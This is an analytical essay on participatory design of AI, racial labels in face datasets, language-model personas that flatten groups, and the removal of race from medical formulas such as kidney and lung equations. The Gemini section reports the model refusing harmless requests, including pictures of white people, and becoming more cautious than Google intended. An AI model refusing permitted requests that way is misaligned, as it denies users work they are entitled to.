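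Lee and colleagues found that the process made the algorithm's distribution of food fairer and showed the charity inconsistencies in its own decisions. This supports the instrumental claim, though in only one organisation. The method is also limited, because participants can't use a ranking of the recipients on offer to argue that the charity should hand out money instead of food.

Models of people's preferences also go out of date. An interviewee who had built a similar system told Delgado and colleagues that participants' priorities shifted as they made the comparisons. Someone who began by wanting food delivered nearby might start to care about poverty elsewhere.

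Birhane and colleagues point out that some benefits of participation, such as confidence and new skills, appear slowly and are hard to measure. That is fair, but projects should still record whether anyone's view changed a decision. Mushkani proposes recording at least who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how. The hospital could publish what its Mixtec patients asked for and what it did about each request.

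### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an institution uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes labelling images, correcting a map or solving the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Birhane and colleagues note that 49,000 online workers helped to build ImageNet, a dataset for training image software. These workers had no say over its purpose.

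Consultation brings people in briefly to advise on a project that someone else controls. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that such a partnership is compatible with a business that profits from people's data. They recommend that companies ask for consent, let people opt out and pay them for their work. They also want a public database of failed participatory projects, since organisations rarely advertise their failures.

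Some of Delgado's interviewees replied that a little participation is better than none. That is often true when the aim is to learn something. For example, one conversation with a Mixtec patient would have exposed the interpreter problem. But a workshop can also leave people worse off. If the hospital had already decided to share ethnic data with insurers, a workshop on the wording of the form would let it claim the patients' support, leaving them less able to object than if they had never attended.

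Interest in participation gives companies and regulators more reason to say they include it. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that every major AI laboratory now holds some form of public consultation and that the EU's AI Act requires stakeholder involvement. "Requires" seems too strong, because the passage Kallina and colleagues quote on participation comes from the Act's chapter on voluntary codes of conduct.

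An institution can guard against participation-washing by announcing in advance which decisions participants can influence. The hospital might tell its patients that they can change the questions but not the federal categories it reports, and that its board will vote on any data sharing. Patients can then decide whether the meetings are worth their time, though they gain no extra power.

### Participation at scale

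Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation conflicts with the way technology companies grow. A company profits by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, but participation has to start again in each place. If a supplier sells patient-record software to 400 hospitals and a proper co-design process costs $50,000, repeating it at every hospital would cost $20 million. The supplier will be tempted to consult one hospital and sell the result to the rest, including those in cities with no Mixtec patients but many Hmong or Haitian ones.

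The conflict is sharper for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, discuss the "participatory ceiling," a limit on what any community can change in a system meant to serve nearly everyone. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) proposes moving participation to more local levels. People in one field, such as medicine, could jointly write norms and build shared data. The communities affected by a particular application could then decide how it uses the model. This would give patients a say over a hospital's chatbot, but not over how the underlying model was trained.

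Meg Young, who studies how the public can hold technology to account, accepts that companies and governments prefer a single, centrally run system, but calls the resulting tensions "not irresoluble". She argues that communities can direct developers to problems that matter locally. Masakhane offers some support for this, because it covered 39 languages by recruiting more participants instead of asking a few people to represent all of them. But its participants were volunteers, and a company that copied the method would have to pay them.

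Giving communities a say is easier for ethnic labels than for models. The software supplier could let each hospital add its own detailed labels, as long as each one mapped onto a federal category for reporting. Local groups could then shape their own lists without the supplier rebuilding anything.

### Those outside the room

A scholar or patient who takes part in a decision may have little in common with the people they are supposed to represent. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Táíwò describes a white journalist who offered him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. But he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood the story concerned. American immigration law had favoured his parents as skilled workers, which helped him into advanced classes and then an academic career. The same advantages that made him likely to receive the offer also set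 him apart from the people in the story.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for cases in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda. Nigerian Americans are among the most successful immigrants in the United States, but a professor from that community does not necessarily know what life is like for Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day.

Designers often take this shortcut. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers spoke for children, actors played patients, and policymakers summarised what affected people wanted. One interviewee recruited colleagues at a technology company to represent their demographic groups, while accepting that its employees were unusual. The hospital's epidemiologist might be Mixtec but speak fluent Spanish, have legal residence and never have needed an interpreter. Community organisations face the same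 difficulty. Masakhane organises online, and Queer in AI consists of people who already work or study in the field. Birhane and colleagues write that invitations to participate usually miss people with little free time, low literacy or no connections.

Táíwò grants that deferring to scholars from excluded groups is often better than what came before, and he does not conclude that institutions should stop listening to them. But he objects to treating deference as enough, because it does not address who gets into the room. He wants people to build new institutions and judge them by results.

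His example is Flint, Michigan, where the city changed its water supply in 2014 and residents soon complained about the colour and smell. State officials insisted that the water was safe and left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out testing kits to their neighbours and proved the report wrong. The state eventually agreed to a $600 million settlement. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was Black, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them, and they needed allies who could test the water, whatever the allies' background.

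In Flint, everyone wanted the lead out of the water. Ethnic labels are harder to agree on because members of a group may want different things. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) warn developers in *Data Justice in Practice* that communities are rarely uniform and that some members have more power than others. Mixtec patients who are citizens may want a label that helps them get interpreters, while undocumented patients may prefer not to be identified.

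Not every group has someone who can settle such disagreements. A tribe with a government can vote, sign a contract and go to court. No body can do this for "Hispanic or Latino" or "Asian", categories that officials created by combining peoples who had no common institutions. Data sovereignty therefore suits Indigenous peoples much better than the racial categories on a census form. An institution that wants racial groups to have a say has to choose which organisations to invite, and so keeps some of the power it meant to share.

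Birhane and colleagues argue that some decisions belong to elected governments, particularly where the law uses force, and that participation organised by a private company cannot replace a vote. On that view, a legislature should decide whether police may use face recognition. But the United States had elected governments when it barred most non-white immigrants from citizenship and when the census adopted the one-drop rule. Minorities therefore have good reason to want a say that does not depend on winning a majority.

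A community's veto can also harm its own members. If the Mixtec association refused to let the hospital record anyone's language, a patient who wanted an interpreter would go without one because of a decision she opposed. The hospital could avoid this by letting each patient decide whether to answer the question and giving the association control over any use of the answers beyond that patient's care.

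## Do the labels describe groups accurately or turn them into stereotypes?

A group that wins its own label on a hospital form still has reason to wonder how software will use it. Benthall and Haynes argued from history and theory that racial labels in software strengthen the belief that races are natural. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) found the same concern in their review of 172 papers and reports, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, and listed it as a type of harm, "reifying essentialist social categories".

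Shelby and colleagues treat stereotyping as a separate harm from reification, which means treating a social category as natural and fixed. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of Black women was stereotyping. Software that assigns every face to male or female reifies gender, even if it attaches no other trait to either group. Shelby and colleagues think reification is especially likely when a model or a paid rater judges someone's race or gender by appearance, which is how Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled FairFace. Their review covers harms that researchers have described, so it can't show how often those harms occur.

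### Four face datasets with the same labels

*One Label, One Billion Faces*, by Zaid Khan and Yun Fu, tests whether the same racial label covers the same sort of face in different datasets. The paper uses FairFace and three smaller datasets that researchers use to test face software for bias (BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). After some categories were merged, all four datasets used the labels Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, so that it learned whatever unwritten rules the annotators had followed, and then gave all four classifiers the same faces.

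On average, every classifier did worse on the other collections than on its own. The one trained on BFW matched the annotators' labels for 90% of the BFW faces held back for testing, but only 64% of the FairFace ones. BFW has 20,000 photographs but only 800 people, so its classifier was trained on little variety. The FairFace classifier fell only from 86% on its own collection to an average of 81% on the others. The collections seem to share basic rules for labeling faces but differ on borderline cases.

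To compare the labels, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement that makes allowance for luck:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of pairs of classifiers that give a face the same label, averaged over all the faces, and C is the share that would match by chance. Four classifiers form six pairs. If three of them label a face Black and the fourth labels it South Asian, three of the six pairs match, and the face counts as 0.5. Suppose P is 0.8 and C is 0.25, as it would be with four equally common labels. Then κ = (0.8 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.73. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

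Across the four collections the average score was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The lowest single score, 0.44, was for the faces that FairFace labels White.

The classifiers might have disagreed because each had seen too few faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. These classifiers mostly agreed with one another more than the original four did, although each had learned from a third as many faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the annotators of different collections followed conflicting rules. But average agreement was only modestly higher, at 0.746 versus 0.727 on RFW's faces and 0.776 versus 0.709 on LAOFIW's, and the classifiers trained on parts of LAOFIW agreed less than the original four did.

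BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person, which allowed a better check of whether the disagreements were noise. The classifiers disagreed repeatedly about the same people, who apparently don't fit the labels in any photograph. American courts have a similar difficulty. Grilo (2026) found that claims of racial discrimination were least likely to succeed when the discrimination did not match the person's own racial identity.

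### Agreement as a warning sign

Khan and Fu were suspicious of the high agreement, which would normally count in a label's favour. They saw no reason why "Black" should be much easier to apply than "White", since all four labels are equally vague and cover enormous numbers of people. They suspected that the collections held a narrow range of Black and Asian faces, and that the classifiers' results agreed because they had learned to recognise the same type. They therefore gathered photographs of eight ethnic groups, two for each label, choosing groups that live far apart for each pair.

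| Label expected from geography | Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Black | Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Asian | Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Asian | Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| South Asian | Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |
| White | Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| White | Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |

Within every pair, the classifiers agreed far more about one group than about the other. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the labels partly encode stereotypes, such as the idea that white people are blond. For the Ethiopians, they also suggest that because most Black Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, collections built largely from American pictures may contain few East Africans.

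The samples are very small. If chance agreement is 0.25, two dissenting labels among the 136 that the classifiers gave the Korean faces would produce the score of 0.96. The margin of error for the Balochi score is roughly 0.15 either way. The gap between the Balochi and Icelandic scores is far too large to be luck, but the order of the Ethiopian, Sardinian and Filipino scores means little. Khan and Fu also chose the pictures by hand from lists of athletes and politicians, from festivals and from travel photography, and travel photographers may prefer faces that look typical of a group.

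The scores also depend on the method used to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance. The usual method bases this chance rate on how often each label comes up, which works badly within a single group. If 107 of the 108 labels given to the Icelandic faces were "White", the chance rate would be close to 100% and the score would be about −0.01. The published 0.94 was presumably calculated with a fixed chance rate, so it is safer to compare the scores with one another, as Khan and Fu mostly do, than to interpret any of them alone.

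The pattern could also arise without anyone holding a stereotype, because a label can fit some faces clearly and others ambiguously. Gambians may look less like people in the other three groups than Ethiopians do, and Balochistan lies between South Asia and the Middle East, which had no label of its own. The scores show which faces the labels fit well, but they can't show whether the annotators had a type in mind, whether the collections left people out, or whether the labels put sharp boundaries on appearance that varies gradually.

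An auditor may learn little about how well a system works for Ethiopians from a good result for "Black" faces. Khan and Fu describe an image-sharpening program that sometimes turned blurred pictures of people from minorities into white faces. The usual remedy is to balance the training pictures by racial label. But a balanced program might still turn a blurred picture of an Ethiopian into the face of a Black person from another group, and a test that used the same labels would count that as a success.

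Human labellers seem to have the same trouble. The two people who labelled race in web pictures for Girrbach and colleagues agreed about as much as these classifiers did.

### Language models that speak for a group

Social scientists and market researchers have begun to use language models in place of some survey participants, telling the model to answer as, for example, a Black woman. The model then has to fill in everything the label is supposed to imply.

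Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared answers from 3,200 people with answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They told each model to speak from the perspective of someone living in America with one of 16 identities, such as an Asian person, a Baby Boomer or a person with impaired vision. Some people answered as members of the group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The nine questions included what life was like for members of the group, what the person thought about immigration, and whether a message was offensive. There were 100 free-text answers for each combination of identity and source.

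Wang and colleagues then used six measures to test whether a model's answers were closer to those of the group's members or to those of the imitators. On the question about life in America, the four models' answers as a white person were significantly closer to the imitators' on 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each model). The figure was 18 of 24 for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person. On two questions about politics, the answers for those two personas were again closer to the imitators' on more than half of the comparisons, as were the answers for women and members of Generation Z, but the white persona's answers were closer on only 15 of 48. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and answered a question about immigration, it wrote that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

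Surprisingly, the white persona sounded most like an outsider's imitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that describes someone as white tends to come from other people. The non-binary and blind personas also sounded like imitations, but because other people write about these groups so often. The Black and Asian personas showed this pattern less consistently. The persona made hardly any difference on tasks that involved judging or rewriting messages.

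The models' answers varied less than people's did for nearly every group, on every question and by nearly all of the four measures of diversity. When Wang and colleagues placed the answers on five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points. The models often described non-binary people as uniformly struggling to have their pronouns respected, whereas one non-binary participant said they used both "he" and "they" and called their situation complicated.

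Wang and colleagues expect newer models to flatten groups too, as long as developers train them in the same way. Training on web text rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that come next in the text, and they argue that this favours a group's most common answer over the rest.

That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Suppose that 70% of non-binary people who describe their lives mention trouble over pronouns and 30% don't. The usual training penalty for each answer in the data is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that answer. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and so nearly always produces the majority answer, has an average penalty of 0.93. Training that minimizes this penalty therefore favors a model that reproduces the variety in its data.

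The flattening probably has other causes. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later tuning, which makes its models better behaved, contributed to the flatness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they also tested an open model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data, and its answers were still flatter than people's. The prompt may matter too. "A Black woman living in America" leaves age, job and region unspecified, while 100 real Black women differ in all of them. The argument about training data still holds, because web text seldom reveals who wrote it, so a model learns more about what people say of a group than about what its members say.

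As one remedy, Wang and colleagues gave the model a name typical of a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label such as "Black man". This often brought its answers closer to those of real Black participants, though white names helped less. They also tried raising the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random, but its answers became nonsensical before they were as varied as people's.

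They also looked at cases in which researchers use identities only to get a wide range of ideas, such as the harms a new app might cause. This did not require mentioning race or gender with any model. Random personal details, such as owning a cat named George, usually produced the widest range, and star signs and personality types did well on one model. Using identities in these prompts therefore adds a risk of caricature and no benefit. When answering as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened with phrases such as "Hey girl!", and when answering as a white man, it opened with "Hey buddy".

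All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and much better ones have replaced them. Penn State describes a later test in which researchers asked more than 1,500 AI personas, run on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, to describe themselves. The personas overemphasised racial markers and used stereotypical language about minorities more than real people with similar backgrounds did. These models are now old too, but the fault had at least persisted in a later generation and appeared in models from three companies.

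Image generators also stereotype groups. Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional dress.

### Gemini's soldiers

Some developers have tried to correct such pictures by adding variety. In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 so that prompts such as "firefighter", which named no race or gender, would produce more diverse people.

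In February 2024, about three weeks after Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received some that showed Black and Asian people in wartime uniforms. Requests for popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers produced similar results, and Gemini often refused to make pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

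Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for footballers or someone walking a dog, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August, with a new image model and at first only for paying users.

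Google did not explain the tuning in detail, but a simple version shows the difficulty. Suppose a generator picks each person's race at random, with a 40% chance of white, whatever the prompt. If a user asks for four German soldiers from 1943, all four will be white in only 0.4⁴, or about 3%, of the pictures. The same rule would give reasonable results for "four people at a bus stop". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* found that many language models also treat groups alike even when the facts differ.

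Removing the correction would not make the pictures accurate, because the generator would fall back on the proportions in its training data, where some groups are scarce and others appear mostly in costume. A request for "a doctor" may have no single accurate answer, since the racial mix of doctors differs between Lagos and Boston, but a request for soldiers of a particular army in a particular year does have one, and Gemini got it wrong. The images came from users who were looking for failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often Gemini went wrong.

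### Reading about racial differences

A dataset can contain crude racial types without changing what anyone believes. Sociologists have tested whether information about race makes people more essentialist by giving them different articles to read.

In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 559 American adults, some participants read a news story about a racial difference in the genetic risk of heart attacks. They believed more strongly in essential differences between races than people who read that race is a social construction or who read nothing. Their beliefs were almost identical to those of people who read an article presenting race as a genetic reality, although their story concerned only one disease.

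Some of the same researchers then studied ancestry tests, which estimate what percentage of a person's ancestors came from each part of the world. *Direct-to-Consumer Racial Admixture Tests and Beliefs About Essential Racial Differences* (Phelan, Link and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 526 people in which information about the tests strengthened belief in essential differences between races. The tests might have been expected to weaken belief in sharply separate races, since their results show most people to be mixtures.

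Taking an ancestry test may affect people differently from reading about one. *Do genetic ancestry tests increase racial essentialism?* reports an experiment that randomly assigned white Americans to receive tests or none and found no significant average effect on essentialism. Among those who took the tests, essentialist beliefs fell in people who knew a lot about genetics and rose in those who knew least. This secondary analysis is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that the same information can affect people in opposite ways.

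These experiments concern genetics, which a bank's audit does not involve. The heart attack story attributed a racial gap to genes, whereas the study of the health-cost algorithm attributed one to spending. Benthall and Haynes worry about engineers working with a column of racial labels, and none of the participants were such engineers. If anything, the results are more awkward for Benthall and Haynes's own proposal, because it would add ancestry data to the system.

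### Less concern about a disease

Publishing a racial disparity may also cause harm unrelated to essentialism. In *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022) gave 1,505 white Americans one of three articles in the autumn of 2020. The first described the spread of Covid-19 without mentioning race. The second reported that racial minorities had suffered a disproportionate number of infections and deaths. The third added that long-standing inequalities in health care had contributed to the disparity.

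| Article | Support for precautions (1–5) | Fear of Covid-19 (1–5) | Empathy for the vulnerable (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of race | 4.29 | 2.79 | 5.88 |
| Racial disparities | 4.15 | 2.77 | 5.92 |
| Disparities and their causes | 4.05 | 2.66 | 5.77 |

Readers of the article explaining the causes were less afraid, less empathetic and less supportive of precautions than those who read nothing about race, although Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues had thought the explanation might protect against a drop in concern. Support was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower, which is small for an individual but could matter to a government that needs people to wear masks.

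The two articles about race did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the study does not show that explaining the causes made things worse. The effect on fear stopped being significant once the researchers accounted for political views, though the effects on support and empathy remained.

Another weakness of the averages is that the researchers adjusted them for how much participants knew about the causes of the disparities. They measured that knowledge after participants had read the articles, and the last article had increased it. Adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the result. In the team's earlier survey of 498 white Americans, the findings looked "markedly different" without the adjustment.

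The effect of information about racial disparities seems to depend as much on the audience as on the message. Stephens-Dougan (2022), in *White Americans' reactions to racial disparities in COVID-19*, tested 591 white Americans and found that telling them about the disparities reduced support for precautions among those who were racially prejudiced. According to *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?*, an experiment by Allison Harell and Evan Lieberman found that support also fell among people with racially biased views but rose among those with less bias.

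The pattern also appears outside Covid-19. The psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt showed white voters in California mugshots of prisoners, then asked them to sign a petition to make a state sentencing law less harsh. About half signed when 25% of the mugshots showed Black men, compared with 27% when 45% did.

These findings are a reason to be careful about publishing racial statistics, but a much weaker reason not to collect them. The manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm, for example, could correct it without persuading the public. The decision to publish is harder for an auditor whose remedy, such as a change in sentencing law, depends on voters. But withholding the figures also harms the people who suffer from a disparity, because they need the figures to complain about it.

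### The race that people give to AI

Most of the experiments above used articles, but people increasingly meet racial and other social categories through AI systems. In a preregistered experiment, with its plan published beforehand, AlDahoul and colleagues showed people AI-generated faces. Inclusive sets of faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases, and less varied sets increased them, whether or not the pictures were labeled as AI-generated. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,065 people. Humanlike chatbots could strengthen the stereotype, but only among conservative women. Effects like these are closer to Benthall and Haynes's claim than those of the genetics articles, because the software itself changed what people believed.

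Users can also supply a racial category when the designers have left it out. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026), in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, studied which race people associate with systems that have no face, voice or name. Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*, describes the experiments. In the first, 459 American adults, with equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, chose a racial group for each of six technologies, including a chatbot, a robot and a self-driving car. On average they chose "White" for 72% of the technologies.

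Because a list of races might have pushed people into an answer, a second group of 465 typed their answers into a blank box. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were white, or about 53% of all answers. The pattern did not depend on the participant's own race. In a further study with a "no race" button, people who chose a race were still more likely to pick white. Participants in Japan and India also tended to associate AI with whiteness.

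The 75% figure overstates how often people think of a chatbot's race unprompted, because participants were asked about race even when they answered in a blank box. The answer "white" doesn't necessarily reveal a stereotype about intelligence either. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that people may also be guessing who writes the software, who uses it and whose knowledge it learned from.

The association seems to affect how people treat AI systems. People who saw AI as whiter tended to trust its recommendations more, though this correlation does not prove that one caused the other. In a stronger test, the researchers described identical systems as trained on data from different groups. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to one described as trained on data from white adults or from unspecified people.

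This is a problem for developers who disclose whose data they used, as supporters of participation want them to. If a company openly built a speech recogniser from recordings of Black speakers, perhaps to make it work better for them, customers might trust the recogniser only with simple jobs. Customers would probably assume the voices were white if the company said nothing.

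## What happened when race was taken out of medical formulas

Medicine provides a fairly good natural test of what happens to people when an institution stops using race to score them. Experiments with articles and pictures can't show this, though they can show how racial labels affect beliefs. For decades American doctors used formulas that adjusted the results for Black patients. Researchers published most of these formulas, so anyone can recalculate a patient's score without race, which the secrecy of the COMPAS formula prevents. Medical bodies changed several of the formulas on known dates, and hospitals recorded who later received a transplant, fell ill or died.

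### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge kidney disease by how much blood plasma the kidneys filter in a minute, adjusted for body size. Healthy young adults score around 100. Measuring this rate directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

In 1999 researchers published an equation that raised the estimate of kidney function for every Black patient by about a fifth. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) quote the original justification, that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", and call it a misconception. Studies had found more creatinine in Black participants than in others whose kidneys worked equally well, but the numbers were small and the muscle explanation was largely a guess.

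The equation's 2009 successor multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose blood test would have given anyone else an estimate of 18 received an estimate of 20.9 (18 × 1.159), and could not yet start building up time. The threshold for Black patients was effectively 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. For a patient whose kidney function was falling by two points a year, the multiplier delayed the start of waiting time by about 16 months.

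The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, and the next year it recommended an equation without race. The researchers who built that equation did more than delete the multiplier. They fitted one curve to Black and non-Black patients together, and it runs between the two old ones. For a 50-year-old man the two published equations give these results:

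| Creatinine (mg per decilitre) | 2009 equation, Black man | 2009 equation, any other man | 2021 equation, any man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 3.5 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.4 |

At 3.7 the Black man now qualifies. At 3.5 a white man who would have qualified under the old equation narrowly misses.

Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, checked it and the old equation against direct measurements. The old equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 points in other patients. The new one typically underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 points in others, so it is no more accurate for Black patients and less accurate for everyone else. The argument for it has to be that the direction of an error matters. A low estimate brings earlier treatment, and Black Americans, who are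 more than three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure, had been getting high estimates. Inker and colleagues also found that adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, made a race-free equation more accurate for both groups.

A low estimate of kidney function can do harm too. Doctors should not prescribe the diabetes drug metformin below an estimate of 30, so a Black patient whose estimate fell from 32 to 29 when race was removed might lose it. Drug decisions have been slower to change, and in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide move to race-free estimates in prescribing.

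### Giving back the lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, barred hospitals from using race-based estimates from July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this did not help Black patients already on the list. In January 2023 OPTN therefore gave hospitals a year to search those patients' records for the earliest blood test that would have qualified them without the multiplier. The date of that test became the start of their waiting time.

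HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports the largest study of the results, in which Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues analysed 181,314 candidates. Hospitals corrected the waiting time of 21,119 Black candidates, who gained a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by about 0.1 a month, as did the rate for everyone else, so the policy probably didn't cause the decline. By June 2025, 7,484 of the candidates with corrected times had received a kidney.

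Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change for other candidates, although moving one person up a waiting list normally moves someone else down. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others, who outnumbered them by more than two to one. The margin of error for the others ran from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7. They may therefore have lost some transplants, but fewer than a fixed supply would imply, perhaps because surgeons were doing more transplants over the period. The study compared rates before and after a policy, so other changes around January 2023 could have affected the result.

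Many people did not receive the correction. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, describes a second study in which 32% of Black candidates' listings received one, with wide variation between hospitals. At the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of the 274 Black patients who were candidates for a correction received one. Another 104 had no suitable blood test in the hospital's records, nine had died, 26 had left the list, and the rest already had a transplant.

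The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) gives two explanations for the missing tests. Some patients learned that they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, and some hospitals had more staff than others to look for old results. So the remedy worked best for patients who had already had decent care. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that getting onto the list in the first place "remains the challenge".

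### Two men and a spirometer

In a lung test, a spirometer measures how much air a patient blows out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy non-smoker of the same age, height, sex and, until recently, race. The standard 2012 equations predicted roughly 15% less air for a Black person than for an otherwise similar white person.

Suppose the race-specific equations predict 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, while the race-neutral equation predicts 3.7 for both. Suppose also that a clinic treats any result below 80% of the predicted value as impaired.

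| Patient | Air in one second | Score with race | Score without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.8 litres | 82% (normal) | 76% (impaired) |
| White man | 3.0 litres | 75% (impaired) | 81% (normal) |

When the lung-function equation included race, it rated the man who blew out less air as the healthier of the two. The race-neutral equation, which the American Thoracic Society has recommended since 2023, reverses both ratings. The name "race-neutral" is slightly odd because, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, the equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. It is neutral in that the same equation is used for every patient.

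James Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated the effects of switching the whole United States to race-neutral equations. About 12.5 million people would gain or lose a diagnosis of impaired breathing. Diagnoses of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. These are projections from survey data, but hospital records show changes in the same direction. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, 22.8% of Black patients moved to a more severe category and 19.3% of white patients moved to a less severe one.

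A new diagnosis can harm a patient as well as help. Lung results can affect chemotherapy doses, disability benefits, insurance premiums and jobs such as firefighting, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. A Black firefighter with a worse score may get treatment sooner but lose the job. Diao and colleagues estimated that the switch to race-neutral formulas would change whether 2.28 million people qualify for certain occupations. Sidra Bonner and colleagues (2023) gave surgeons a description of a Black patient with lung cancer, and those who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing the diseased lobe, the usual way to cure the cancer.

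Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital use and death about equally well. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* similarly found no advantage for race in predicting breathlessness or the damage visible on lung scans. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* provided a more direct test by examining what happened to patients at a single hospital whose classifications changed. Black patients whom the new equation moved from normal to abnormal had much the same lung function over time as Black patients whom both equations rated abnormal. White patients whom it moved to normal resembled those whom both rated normal. This is good evidence that the new classifications are more accurate, though other hospitals should repeat the study.

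Clinics also had not always known a patient's race, which the old equations required. At the hospital described in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, patients reported their own race or the technician inferred it. A correction that doctors defended as biological could therefore depend on how a technician perceived the patient's race.

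### Cancers that the race-free model missed

The best evidence for keeping race in medical formulas comes from research on colorectal cancer. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients in southern California who had had surgery. They built one model with race and one without it to predict whether the cancer would return within three years. Patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more counted as needing closer follow-up.

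| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Recurrence-free patients flagged, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
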